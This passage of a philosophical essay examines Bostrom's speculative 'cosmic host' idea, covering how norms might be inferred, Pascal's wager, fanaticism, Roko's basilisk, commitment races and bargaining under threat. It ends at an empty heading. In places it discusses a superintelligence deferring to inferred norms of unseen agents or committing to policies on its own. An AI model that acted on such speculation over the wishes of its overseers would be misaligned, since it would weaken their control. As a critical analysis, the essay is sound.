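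The method starts with agents who are disposed to cooperate, so it presupposes much of what it is meant to show. We can use it to infer what a cooperative host might want, but not whether the host is cooperative.

The list may also omit a lot. A future could satisfy all five principles and contain no friendship, play, art or discovery. Humans would see that as a great loss, but it is unclear whether anyone else would. These things may be valuable in themselves, or they may be habits that evolution gave to short-lived animals that needed to explore and get along. A middle view is that advanced minds might value richly organised structures of any kind and object to a universe filled with copies of one simple thing. A host with those values would have some reason to care about a small, unusual ecosystem, even if nothing in it could feel.

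### Microbes on a moon

Suppose the microbes on the icy moon cannot feel anything, and that Earth microbes would spread through the ocean and could never be removed. A careless research probe would bring modest benefits, most of which scientists could get later by cleaner methods. Settling the moon for its resources would be a much bigger step, with larger gains.

| Method | A careless probe | Settling the moon for its resources |
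|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's guesses | Avoid | Unclear, since gathering resources conflicts with doing no harm |
| Values of likely cooperators | Probably avoid | Depends on how many prefer the microbes to what the resources could buy |
| Respect for boundaries | Avoid, but the reason may be weak | Avoid, unless microbes count for almost nothing |
| The expected answer | Avoid | Depends on the wording of the question |
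| The minimal set of norms | Wait for a cleaner probe | Wait, and perhaps settle later |

All five methods give some reason to sterilise the drill, though the reasons differ. If Bostrom's guesses are right, the microbes may be an example of something the host values, and modesty is a reason to wait. Likely cooperators might include people who love wild nature, scientists who want clean samples, agents who want life to spread, and others who fear that imported life would one day evolve into animals that suffer.

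The boundary norm is hard to apply here. The ice and the cell membranes are clear boundaries, but microbes cannot consent to anyone crossing them. A strict reading would therefore forbid all visits, while a looser one would not require consent where nobody can give it. When a reader raised the similar case of grass, Critch replied that its boundaries may have very little moral value, but still more than zero. That would be enough to rule out pointless contamination but not settlement with large benefits.

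In Critch's guessing game, almost any civilisation would call it bad to "contaminate" a living world, because the word implies damage. If asked whether it is good to spread life to a new ocean, a civilisation might well be expected to answer "good". The same drill could prompt either question, and the game doesn't determine which one a host would ask.

Impartiality and the priority given to suffering are irrelevant if the microbes have no welfare. The norms of accurate belief and caution still favor leaving the moon alone, because contamination would permanently destroy evidence. But once scientists had studied the ocean and preserved samples, the minimal norms would give little reason to leave it alone. The essay that proposes these norms mentions that the host might want to preserve diversity. That would be a more lasting reason, but only if the host valued diversity for its own sake.

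### Human guessers

The five methods may share errors, so their agreement should not count as five separate confirmations. Suppose each method is right 70 percent of the time, and we start with even odds that the host objects to contamination. Five matching answers would raise the odds of an objection to about 69 to 1 if the methods' errors were independent, but only to 7 to 3 if all five repeat a single human intuition.

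The results may well reflect a shared human intuition, since humans devised every method and most of the results would please an educated liberal. To guard against bias, Bostrom suggests asking how things would look to a disinterested observer, or to observers with different cultures or evolutionary origins. This can expose some prejudices, but a human still has to imagine the observer. Critch recommends looking for cases in which careful reasoning leads to an unwelcome conclusion. He tentatively offers the example that civilisations would think it good to acknowledge that AI systems might have experiences that matter, which he believes goes against popular opinion. But many humans already think so, which makes the example weak evidence that the method can reach conclusions independent of human views.

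Another weakness of inferring norms from their usefulness is that communities do not always adopt useful ones. Bostrom describes how a minority can spread a norm by blaming people who break it, until others find it easier to join in than to resist. A group may also misjudge what a norm will require. "Help anyone in need!" may benefit a small group but have strange consequences once the group meets vast numbers of people it could easily help. A host's norms might have arisen in similar ways, in which case no outsider could deduce them from their benefits. Bostrom thinks that a host with superintelligence and plenty of time may have closed the gap between its ideals and its practice. Doing so would correct honest mistakes, but might not remove norms that persist because they suit whoever enforces them.

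The host may object to how we guess what it wants. Bostrom suggests that it could judge how we reach a decision as well as the decision itself, and that a newcomer who calculates how to get the most out of the host may already be behaving badly. He adds, "Game theory may be morally suspect." Most of the methods depend on game theory to some degree, although a host whose members coordinate by modelling one another could hardly object to all of it.

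### How norms form and whose preferences count

The content of a norm probably depends on how it formed. Civilisations that meet can negotiate, but the delays are so long that each may get only one real move. They may also be unable to check what happens deep inside one another's territory. Norms that form through contact would therefore tend to cover what the parties can verify at their borders, such as expansion and weapons, and would probably not cover microbes on a moon far inside someone's territory.

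A strong civilisation might also spread norms beyond the region it controls. On Earth, great powers have often found it easier to influence other countries than to govern them, and the same may be true in space. These norms would reflect what the strong civilisation wants. It might tell us to leave the moon alone because it loves wild places, or because it plans to use the ice itself. None of the five methods is much good at predicting norms that depend on one party's particular interests.

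Norms that arise from correlated choices would be broader, because each civilisation has to choose a policy that others could arrive at without communicating. "Avoid irreversible harm" is a better candidate than a rule about drills. These norms fit the reasoning of Critch and Oesterheld best, but they depend on civilisations thinking alike. The more varied a host's members are, the fewer norms they could all share. A host might also have strict duties for members who can run simulations of conscious beings and simpler ones for newcomers like us.

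Even if we knew what every member wanted, we would still have to know how much each one counts. Suppose a host contains 900 small civilisations with one unit of resources each and 100 large ones with 1,000 units each. The small ones want people to leave living moons alone, and the large ones want to mine them. Leaving the moons alone has 90 percent support if every civilisation counts equally, but less than 1 percent if they are weighted by resources. If one of the large civilisations could defeat all the others, its wishes might be the only ones that mattered. Bostrom also mentions other possibilities, such as extra votes for older civilisations or for those with certain kinds of preferences.

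We might have some influence over the result. In the 2022 draft, Bostrom distinguishes offering the host information, which it would probably accept freely, from pressing our own preferences, which would require some sort of budget. We might earn one through our strength and resources, or receive one under a norm that looks after the weak. Every member of the host might get a fixed allowance, or a generous member might give us part of its own. He expects any budget to be modest, since the universe appears to be large and we are small.

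### Whether advanced minds would agree

The weighting matters less if advanced civilisations all come to want much the same thing. Bostrom gives three reasons why they might. Some thinkers have held that sufficiently enlightened individuals arrive at the same preferences. Societies that can consult AI advisers and redesign themselves might be drawn towards the same values. And although an unaligned AI could in principle have any goal, AI systems that depart from their makers' intentions might nearly all do so in the same direction. Bostrom doesn't think the lack of convergence on Earth so far is strong evidence against this, because technology will change the conditions in which societies develop.

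Practical pressures may also push civilisations towards agreement. *Morality as Cooperation Part I: Humans* points out that, as humans gained more destructive technology, they also developed laws, courts, constitutions and non-proliferation treaties. If civilisations that fail to do this tend to destroy themselves, the survivors may have similar institutions. Any civilisation that relies on AI advisers also needs to be able to audit and correct them, so civilisations with different origins might adopt similar safeguards. These pressures would produce agreement about how to avoid disaster more readily than about what is worth having.

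Charles Lineweaver, an astronomer, doubts that evolution tends to produce minds like ours. Octopuses have dextrous limbs but have never built anything like our technology. He thinks dolphins have no radio telescopes because they don't need them, not because they lack intelligence. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) reach a related conclusion from the timing of major steps in evolution. They think several of these steps, the last of which was language, were extremely improbable. Both arguments give more reason to expect few advanced civilisations than to expect disagreement among them. An octopus-like species that never builds technology will not be a member of the host. But the species that do build it may get there by different routes and with different ways of thinking.

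Other critics question whether agents with different goals would want the same means. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek things like resources and survival. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) modelled agents with randomly chosen preferences and found only weak tendencies to leave less to chance, keep future choices open and protect their desires from change. Nathaniel Sharadin (2025) argued that, on the main accounts of what it takes to promote a goal, an agent has no overriding reason to acquire resources regardless of its goal.

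Gallow's result gives some support to the principle of caution, since irreversible acts close off future choices, but an agent that keeps its own options open need not care about other agents' options. A host could also be full of resource-seekers even if most possible minds do not seek resources, because civilisations that expand are the most likely to belong to a host. These members might agree that resources are valuable but disagree about who should have them.

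### Preferences that refer to their owner

Some agents could have identical preferences and gain nothing from one another because those preferences are indexical, meaning that what they refer to depends on who has them. If two superintelligences each think "I want high reward", each wants the reward for itself. "I want there to be many forests" is not indexical, so anyone who plants a forest helps satisfy everyone who has that preference.

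We cannot always please a host by building a machine that shares its values. In Bostrom's example, a host made up of superintelligences that want high reward for themselves gains little if we build another that wants high reward for itself. They might prefer us to build one that wants them to get high reward. Even this would help only if our machine could do something for them, which is doubtful if they are permanently out of reach.

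Bostrom uses the example against an argument he considers very shaky, that the host's existing members could not fairly complain about any superintelligence we build. The argument assumes that civilisations like ours built every member of the host, and that any goal we might give a superintelligence is already common among them, so ours would be one more draw from the same distribution. Bostrom objects that the host may have members with quite different origins, its norms may favour the powerful over the numerous, and some of its members may have indexical preferences.

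Selfish members of a cosmic host might still agree on norms. If they can affect one another, each wants the others to leave its property alone, so a norm of respecting boundaries could suit them all. But selfish members who could never affect us or be affected by us would have no reason to want anything from us, and would not object if we contaminated the moon.

Bostrom thinks the host may care less about exactly what a newcomer wants than about how well it cooperates. He suggests that cooperativeness depends partly on the newcomer's decision theory and partly on whether a modest amount of resources would largely satisfy it. He notes that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. If he is right, we could be acceptable neighbours without knowing much about the host's preferences.

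### What a superintelligence could find out

If Bostrom is right that a superintelligence would be better than humans at working out cosmic norms, its clearest advantage would be on questions that reasoning alone can answer. Given a description of a population of civilisations, it could determine which agreements would be stable, which compromise satisfies a set of axioms, and which answer the members would expect one another to give. It could also find difficult arguments that humans miss in Critch's game.

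An agent cannot work out what a cosmic host wants by reasoning alone. It also needs evidence about whether a host exists, how often life begins, how often life develops technology, and what kinds of machines it goes on to build. A superintelligence could build better telescopes, look for traces of alien technology and test physics for signs that we are in a simulation. It might also simulate the evolution of many civilisations and count the values that emerge, but the results would depend on its starting assumptions. If the simulated creatures could suffer, running the simulations might violate the norms they were meant to discover.

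Some norms might depend on accidents, such as which two civilisations met first or which faction won a war a billion years ago. If no signal from those events can ever reach us, even a superintelligence could only estimate how likely each outcome was. It could be fairly confident only about norms that arise in most possible histories. A superintelligence trained on human writing might also inherit human assumptions about what other minds want, though it could check those assumptions against far more possibilities than we can.

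If the microbes on the moon arose independently of life on Earth, then life began twice around one star and is probably common elsewhere, which makes distant civilisations somewhat more likely. Contamination could leave scientists unable to tell whether the microbes had a separate origin.

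## Handling opposed hosts, threats and small probabilities

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that a prudent person should wager on God's existence, because a believer stands to gain an infinite reward and gives up only finite goods. The case for following a cosmic host's norms can look similar. Compliance requires little and the host's favour may be very valuable, so even a small credence that the host exists seems enough to justify complying. The best-known reply to Pascal is that he considered only one god. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes how easy it is to come up with more rival gods. One philosopher imagined, for every real number, a god who prefers contemplating that number to any other activity.

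We can just as easily imagine hosts that want opposite things. One simulator may reward people who defer to the beings above them. Another may be studying how civilisations behave when they think nobody is watching, and may end any simulation whose inhabitants start performing for an audience. Suppose our credence is 0.010 in the first and 0.009 in the second, with 1,000 units at stake in each case. The expected value of deferring is then 0.010 × 1,000 − 0.009 × 1,000 = +1 unit. But an error of 0.005 in either credence changes that value by 5 units, and nobody can estimate the motives of unseen simulators to within half a percentage point. If deferring also loses us 1 unit, as in earlier examples, we gain nothing even if both credences are exactly right.

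Raising the stakes does not help, as the philosopher Craig Duncan shows in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*. He first rejects an ambitious form of the objection, on which any chance at all of a god who favours sceptics makes disbelief as good a bet as belief. If an urn held a million balls, only one of them white, anyone would choose a lottery ticket that wins on a black ball over one that wins on the white ball, however large the prize, so the probabilities must matter.

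Duncan then treats salvation as an arbitrarily large finite reward. Suppose *S* is at stake either way and compliance loses us 1 unit. We should then comply only if our credence in a host that favours compliance exceeds our credence in one that opposes it by more than 1/*S*. As *S* grows, that margin shrinks towards zero, and the decision depends on which of two guesses is slightly larger. Duncan thinks a responsible person cannot rank a god who favours Christians above one who favours sceptics, partly because the gospels contradict one another and were written decades after the events. We do not have even that sort of testimony for most kinds of cosmic host.

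### Why possible hosts may not cancel out

Defenders of Pascal reply that some gods are more probable than others. William Lycan and George Schlesinger, for instance, favour an absolutely perfect god because that hypothesis is simpler than its rivals. Some hosts also seem more probable than others. A host that wants us to avoid stepping on cracks is no more likely than one that wants us to step on them, so those two cancel out. But it is much easier to think of reasons why a host would object to the destruction of a rare ecosystem than why it would insist on it.

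Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence disposed to find out what the host wants, and to do it, would suit hosts with very different or opposite values. It would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. The argument is weaker for two hosts at war, since each might want the superintelligence on its own side, and it fails for the simulator who wants to see how we behave unprompted.

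The objection also has less force against norms that many possible hosts share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* point out that rival gods undermine the wager only if their demands exclude one another. If a common core of belief is enough for salvation, the believer need not know trivial details about God. Suppose we have a credence of 0.08 in hosts that reward us for keeping promises to weaker beings, and 0.01 in hosts that punish us for it. Keeping the promises is worth +70, and an error of 0.005 in these credences cannot make that negative. The many-gods objection therefore removes most of our reason to follow the commands of particular hosts, but much less of our reason to follow norms that many hosts share.

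We still have to know which norms those are. *What can we say about the cosmic host* lists the idea that superintelligences and aliens think similarly as an assumption that needs better grounding. The host might also be what Michael Martin called a perverse master, a god who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards those who don't. Anyone can invent a perverse host for any norm, and most of these deserve almost no credence. But one version is fairly believable, because Bostrom himself suggests that the host may think badly of newcomers who calculate. Such a host would punish people for that motive, so it would not punish someone who kept promises out of decency.

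Another response is that following some host is better than following none, even if we cannot tell which is the right one. Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal piles of hay, would have done better to pick either. This would be good advice if every possible host preferred a rival's followers to people who ignored hosts, but the simulator who studies unprompted behaviour prefers the people who ignore hosts.

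Correlation can also break the symmetry. If our choices matter only as evidence about what distant agents do, hosts whose members reason as we do matter more. Suppose the credences are still 0.010 and 0.009, but complying raises the chance of the first host's favour by 0.2 and the chance of the second host's hostility by only 0.02, because the second host's members think so differently from us. Complying is then worth 2 − 0.18 = +1.82. It would be the worse choice only if the credence in the second host exceeded 0.10, more than ten times the assumed value. Similarity doesn't break the symmetry in this way for simulators, because they can watch us and respond even if they think nothing like us.

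### Tiny probabilities of huge stakes

In the many-gods problem, two comparable credences support opposite actions. Fanaticism is a different problem, in which one tiny credence outweighs everything else because the stakes are so high. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Hayden Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that, for any guaranteed amount of moral value, some tiny chance of an enormous amount is better.

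Suppose we have a credence of 0.1 in a host whose favour is worth 100 units, for an expected value of 10. Someone then describes a vast host whose favour is worth 10<sup>15</sup> units. Even if we give this second host a credence of one in a trillion, its expected value is 1,000, so its wishes override those of the first host, which we consider a hundred billion times more probable. Someone could then describe an even more extravagant host whose wishes override those of the second.

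Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote a dialogue about it. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger keeps raising the reward, faster than Pascal's doubts grow, until he offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life and Pascal hands over the wallet. With a cosmic host, the same problem can arise without a mugger, because we can invent the offer ourselves.

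The simplest defence is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing* traces this proposal from d'Alembert and Buffon in the eighteenth century to philosophers writing today. Its weakness is that the result depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If the threshold is one in a billion, we consider a kind of host with a probability of one in a million. But if we divide it into 10,000 equally likely varieties, each has a probability of one in ten billion, and we ignore them all.

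Another defence is to put a ceiling on utility, so that no reward can be large enough to make up for a tiny probability. Suppose an amount of value *x* has a utility of *x*/(*x* + 1,000), which never reaches 1. If the world contains nothing else of value, a guaranteed 10 units is about ten times as good as a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 units. But if the world already contains 100 million units, the curve is almost straight over the relevant range, and the gamble is about ten times as good as the guarantee. The right choice then depends on how much value exists in places we cannot affect, which is awkward for anyone who thinks the universe is very large.

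Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that every way of avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks at least this bad. One is that rankings of options depend on remote events, including events in ancient Egypt. Another is that we must refuse some trade-off that looks attractive. In one series of gambles, each step multiplies the prize by a billion and makes winning 1 percent less likely than before. Each step looks like an improvement, yet after 2,300 of them the chance of winning is below one in ten billion. Avoiding fanaticism means stopping at some step, and no stopping place looks right. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the more plausible option.

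A third response is to doubt the story more as the promised reward increases. Robin Hanson suggested giving a very low prior probability to any claim that one person can affect vast numbers of others, since few people could be in that position. Yudkowsky objected that this could require us to reject such a claim even despite overwhelming evidence. Hanson's penalty would greatly lower the probability of a story in which our civilisation alone determines the fate of a million others. It would hardly affect evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), where the distant agents are in the same position as we are.

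Infinite rewards make things worse, because if the host's favour is infinitely valuable, any course of action that leaves some chance of gaining it has infinite expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who ignores Pascal's wager and goes out for a hamburger. She may still end up believing in God one day, so her expected reward is also infinite, and she has no reason, on expected utility grounds, to prefer going to church.

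The case for respecting a host need not be fanatical. Most of the earlier worked examples used credences of several percent, and ECL need not depend on a small probability either. A reader worried about fanaticism could set aside every host with a probability below, say, one in 10,000 and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the recommendation relied on the same kind of argument as the mugger's. The division problem remains, but it matters less for a check on our reasoning than for a rule that has to settle every case.

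### When the evidence supports no precise credence

Fanaticism at least gives clear advice, whereas cluelessness leaves us with none, because the evidence doesn't support any particular credence and reasonable credences support opposite choices. The figures of 0.010 and 0.009 were invented. We might be able to say only that the first host's probability lies between 0.005 and 0.020 and the second's between 0.004 and 0.018. With 1,000 units at stake, deferring could then be worth anywhere from −13 to +16. Raising the stakes to a million units only widens the range to between −13,000 and +16,000.

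Much of this uncertainty may be harmless. Let *h* be the probability that there is a host that cares whether we defer, and *r* the probability that such a host would reward deference rather than punish it. The expected gain from deferring is 1,000*h*(2*r* − 1), which is positive whenever *r* is above one half. We can therefore be very unsure whether a host exists and still know that deferring is the better bet, provided we know that a host would probably reward it. If our estimate of *r* ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, learning more about whether a host exists will not tell us whether to defer.

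Philosophers disagree about how to act on a range of credences. A permissive rule requires an act only if it is best under every credence in the range, so here we may either defer or not. Under a cautious rule, we choose the act with the highest worst-case expected value. That means not deferring, which has an expected value of 0, because the expected value of deferring could be as low as −13. Taking the midpoint gives deferring an expected value of +1.5, but this treats the range as a single estimate, which we don't have.

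According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Pascal's wager faces a similar difficulty because it fails if someone's credence in God is a range that includes zero. Susanna Rinard replies that if God might or might not exist, rationality requires the whole range to lie above zero, and the wager then works as well as before. Her reply helps less with a host whose rewards are finite, because a probability above zero may still be too low to matter. The reply also applies equally to the opposed host.

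The problem is harder still if a host could have motives that no human has thought of. Suppose the hosts we have thought of favour deferring by +1, and there is a further 5 percent chance of a host whose motives nobody has imagined, again with 1,000 units at stake. Those unknown motives could raise or lower the total by as much as 50.

If we know nothing that bears on the unknown motives, it is reasonable to assume that they balance out, as hosts with opposite views about stepping on cracks do. That assumption is harder to defend if we have fragments of evidence on both sides that we cannot weigh, as we do about whether a host would welcome a new superintelligence. A superintelligence could think of many more possible motives than we can, which is a reason to keep options open until someone better informed can choose. But an unknown host might also object to waiting.

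### Threats from unseen agents

The hosts considered so far have fixed preferences. An agent that makes threats bases its actions on how it expects us to react, so our policy towards threats affects how many we face.

Suppose a threatener wants 10 units from its target. If the target refuses, the threatener can inflict a harm of 50, but doing so uses up 5 of its own units. If the target yields with probability *y*, the threat is worth 10*y* − 5(1 − *y*) to the threatener, so threats are profitable against targets that yield more than a third of the time. An agent that yields to threats it has only imagined is even worse off, because anyone who can model it can profit without sending a message.

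Suppose an agent facing a threat loses 10 if it yields and 50 if it refuses. Once the threat has been made, both causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) can recommend yielding. Updateless decision theory (UDT) compares policies instead. Suppose also that the threatener predicts an agent's policy correctly 90 percent of the time and threatens only agents it expects to yield. Agents with a policy of refusing then face a threat 10 percent of the time and lose 5 on average, while those with a policy of yielding face one 90 percent of the time and lose 9. UDT therefore recommends refusing, and a CDT or EDT agent that expected such threats would want to commit to refusing in advance.

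Refusing blackmail is better than yielding only if the threatener predicts accurately enough who would yield. If the threatened harm is 50 and the threatener's accuracy is below about 83 percent, refusers are harmed by mistake so often that yielding is the better policy. If the harm is 1,000, the threatener must be right 99 percent of the time before refusing is better. Some agents might also carry out cruel threats for their own sake, and a policy of refusal would not deter them.

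An unseen threatener, though, sends no message, so its target must work out that it exists, what it demands and what it will do if refused. Humans cannot do this with any accuracy, and for each demand we imagine, we can also imagine a threatener who demands the opposite.

An agent can refuse threats and still take some penalties into account. A civilisation that stops cooperating with a cheat may be protecting itself, and may be better off as a result. A threatener, by contrast, makes itself worse off by harming its target, and would have no reason to do so if it could not influence the target's behaviour. Treutlein notes, however, that the line between extortion and a fair trade depends on what we take the default outcome to be, and with a host we have never met, the default is unclear.

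### Roko's basilisk

The best-known imagined threat of this kind is Roko's basilisk. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that an otherwise benevolent superintelligence might punish people who knew it could exist but hadn't worked to create it. The AI could not affect the past, but people who foresaw the punishment might help build it sooner. Roko used timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory (FDT), to link the AI's later choice to their earlier choices. According to one later account, he meant this as an argument against building such an AI.

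Yudkowsky, who co-founded the forum, deleted the post and banned the topic for five years, and the ban made the basilisk famous. He later said he did not believe the argument, but that Roko had described someone having nightmares about it and that some other version might work.

The argument has several independent faults. By the time the AI exists, people have already built it, so punishing them would achieve nothing further. The AI would have a reason to punish only if people's earlier decisions had depended on an accurate prediction that it would. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans don't know enough about a future AI to make such a prediction. If people refuse to act on such threats, the AI has no reason to make them. A benevolent superintelligence would also have reasons not to torture anyone. Finally, a different AI might punish those who *had* helped to build the basilisk, which raises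 the many-gods objection again.

Someone can accept acausal reasoning and still recognize those faults. Anyone who accepts FDT or UDT has an especially good reason to reject the basilisk, since both can support a policy of refusing threats.

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about cooperation between programs, goes further. He believes that no powerful information hazards about acausal trade survive clear and careful reasoning. An information hazard is an idea that harms people who learn it. He has heard that the topic damaged some people's mental health, and he blames presentations that dwell on the worst possible trades. He expects civilisations to share norms that are mostly familiar and benign. He argues that most species that exist want to go on existing, so they are unlikely to support norms that forbid survival. He also expects the norms to give newcomers time to reflect and to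 let them reject what they cannot endorse.

This is a considered judgement, not a proven result. The proofs about programs show that certain agents can cooperate, but they don't rule out an agent profiting from a threat. The judgement also concerns careful reasoners, so it gives limited reassurance about anxious people or a powerful AI system that reasons badly. Critch's case is strongest for humans, who know so little about any particular unseen agent that it has almost no means of blackmailing them.

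### Commitment races

If a policy of refusal protects an agent, the agent may be tempted to commit to one early and to demand much more than safety. Daniel Kokotajlo described the result in 2019 as a commitment race, in which agents hurry to bind themselves before others do.

Suppose two civilisations have 10 units to divide. Each can commit to taking 8 or stay flexible. If only one commits, the other accepts the remaining 2. If both stay flexible, they take 5 each, and if both commit, they fight and get nothing. On causal reasoning, a civilisation does better by committing if it thinks the other is less than 60 percent likely to commit.

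When civilisations cannot communicate, committing early means committing before working out what the other side has done, almost regardless of the date. A civilisation that thinks longer may discover that the other is already committed to taking 8, and then its best reply is to accept 2. Knowing more, which usually helps, can therefore leave it worse off. Each civilisation thus has a reason to commit while it still knows very little, when it is most likely to choose badly. This incentive would be a particular danger for a superintelligence that has just begun thinking about other civilisations.

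The similarity that supports cooperation also weakens the case for racing to commit. If the two civilisations make the same choice with probability *q*, an EDT agent expects 8(1 − *q*) from committing and 2 + 3*q* from staying flexible. Flexibility is better once *q* is above 6/11, about 55 percent, so civilisations that reason very differently may still have reason to race.

A less dangerous commitment is a conditional one, such as a promise to accept any reasonable division that the other side would also accept. This can still fail if the two sides disagree about what is reasonable. Two civilisations that each refuse anything they consider extortion may end up fighting, each convinced that the other made the threat.

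### Norms that formed under threat

Treutlein gives an example in which threats change the terms of cooperation. It is essentially a prisoner's dilemma in which one player can also punish the other. In the table below, the host is the player who can punish, and the newcomer's payoff is listed first.

| | Host cooperates | Host defects | Host punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
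| **Newcomer defects** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without any cooperation, the host and the newcomer both defect and get 3 each. If they would also defect after failing to agree, the Nash bargaining solution is for both to cooperate and get 4 each. If the host can instead commit to punishing the newcomer when they fail to agree, the fallback, which Treutlein calls the threat point, becomes −3 for the newcomer and 2 for the host. The bargaining solution then gives the newcomer 2.5 and the host 4.75. This leaves the newcomer worse off than if neither had cooperated, even though the host never carries out the punishment.

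John Nash defended the threat point with plausible axioms in 1953, and Treutlein proves that agents with suitable beliefs about one another could sustain the outcome. Treutlein still thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to such coercion. He thinks threats should matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, since nobody makes an explicit threat, but he leaves the question open.

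If cosmic norms formed in this way, agreeing to them might not benefit everyone who agrees. A newcomer's only prudential reason to comply might be fear of punishment, and a policy of refusal might be better still. The norms would also be harder to infer. Distant agents who all favour the Nash solution would still have to guess whether the others start from 3 and 3 or from −3 and 2, which lead to different norms.

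### Groups that leave the compromise

Even without threats, some members may do better by cooperating only with one another. In another of Treutlein's examples, three civilisations each get 3 by pursuing their own goals. The first two can get 5 each by helping each other, while the third can produce at most half a unit for each of them. The Nash solution for all three gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third, which contributes least, about 5.67. The first two would rather leave and get 5 each. An outcome of 5, 5 and 3 is stable, meaning that no group could leave and make all its members better off, but the third civilisation then gains nothing from the others' cooperation.

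Cooperation between others can also harm a bystander. In another example, the three civilisations get 5, 5 and 15 when each pursues its own goals, because the third happens to benefit from what the other two do for themselves. If those two pursue a shared goal instead, they get 8 each and the third falls to 5. A compromise would have to provide 8, 8 and 15 to satisfy all three, which is impossible. Therefore, no agreement that leaves everyone at least as well off as before is stable.

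Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists if values in different places simply add up and each group expects outsiders to form whatever threat-free alliances would help it least. In this example, the stable outcome is 8, 8 and 5. So a stable set of cosmic norms might exist and still leave some civilisations worse off than if the others had never learned to cooperate.

These results count against the idea that many cooperative civilisations would naturally settle on a single set of norms. They might divide into blocs, each with norms that suit its own members, and a distant newcomer would have to guess which bloc its choices were correlated with. Humans have little to contribute at present and resemble the third civilisation in the first example. A bloc that cared about the weak, or that expected our successors to control a useful amount of resources, might still include us.

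A newcomer would face the many-gods problem again if there were rival blocs, this time with hosts that have good reasons for their differences. Bostrom suggests that a good cosmic citizen might help reduce the conflict, as outside countries sometimes do in human wars by sending humanitarian aid, upholding the laws of war and proposing settlements that leave both sides better off. He also warns that clumsy meddling can do harm and draw the third party into the fight.

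## Deciding whether the norms bind morally

If a cosmic host could neither reward nor punish us, and its choices had no connection with ours, we would have no prudential reason to follow its norms. Bostrom thinks we might still have a moral reason, on any of three grounds. The constitutive ground is that morality consists partly of cosmic norms, or idealised versions of them. The derivative ground is that our ordinary duties to cooperate and defer extend to the host. The epistemic ground is that moral truth does not depend on what anyone wants, but the host probably knows it better than we do.

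The constitutive and epistemic grounds assume opposite views of what morality is, so anyone who is sure of its nature must reject at least one of them. Someone who is unsure could still see each as some reason to follow the norms.

### Morality as the norms of a community

The constitutive ground rests on Bostrom's theory in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*. According to this theory, each of us builds a mental model to predict which of our actions would anger other people. Their friends may get angry too, so we learn to predict the reactions of a whole group. The group comes to agree, openly or tacitly, on rules and on sanctions such as gossip and exclusion, and powerful people have more say in what is agreed.

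On this theory, a society's moral norms are the rules that would describe people's reactions if we idealised those reactions slightly. Suppose villagers condemn a man for taking a cow because they don't know he paid for it. They would stop if he showed them the receipt, so the village has no norm against what he did. Bostrom keeps the idealisation slight because we need to know how people will actually treat us, and neighbours who would forgive you only after a million years of reflection will still condemn you today.

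If these patterns of praise and blame are definite enough, there are moral facts, and a community can be wrong about its own moral facts. But these facts may differ between communities. Bostrom imagines one community with the norm that everybody ought to favour blue people exclusively, and another with the same norm about green people. If the two live apart, each may mean something different by "ought". If they mix, it is more useful to say that they disagree, and that a view is correct if it would prevail under slightly idealised conditions. If neither would prevail, both are wrong.

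Someone whose society would reject her view even after reflection might still be right by the norms of a larger community, which Bostrom calls "higher morality". The cosmic host is the largest such community. Its norms might also be far more idealised than ours, since superintelligent members could work out what they would think after very long reflection. Bostrom adds that we cannot ignore local norms, and may have to act like diplomats when norms at different levels conflict.

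The step from human communities to a cosmic one is the weakest part of the theory. A chess club is subject to national law because its members live in the country and deal with its courts. A host that never contacts us takes no part in our practices of praise and blame. We could apply the reasoning about the blue and green communities and say that the host is right about what we "ought*" to do, where "ought*" is the host's word and matters mainly to someone studying the host's practices. The constitutive ground is therefore more plausible for a host that will one day deal with us than for one that never will.

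### The Euthyphro problem

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask the same about a cosmic host's norms. If they are right only because the host holds them, cruelty would be right if the host approved of it. If the host holds them because they are right, something other than the host makes them right, and the host is at best a guide to what is right.

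Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with theological voluntarism, the view that at least some moral facts depend on God's will. *Euthyphro Dilemma* notes that the problem arises whether those facts depend on God's commands, intentions, desires or emotions. Bostrom therefore cannot avoid it by basing morality on a host's preferences and agreements instead of its orders.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) describes a reply from Robert Adams, who identifies wrongness with being contrary to the commands of a *loving* God. Adams applies this only to obligation and holds that justice and benevolence do not depend on God's commands. God can therefore have good reasons for what he commands, and a loving God would not command cruelty for its own sake. Some critics object that torture would still be obligatory if such a God commanded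 it, even though such a God could not.

Adams's reply is harder to apply to a cosmic host. Theists generally hold that God is good by definition, but a host is defined only as dominant. If we said that its norms bind us only when the host is just and benevolent, we would need to know what justice and benevolence require before we could tell whether the norms bind. We also already have reason to be just and benevolent without a host.

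A host could still settle some questions that morality leaves open. If several ways to divide unclaimed space were equally fair and the host's members chose one, their choice might make it wrong to take a share that would otherwise have been permissible. Moral duties often depend on arbitrary choices like this, such as which side of the road a country drives on. This gives the constitutive ground a limited role, in cases where the options were already morally acceptable.

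### If the norms are cruel

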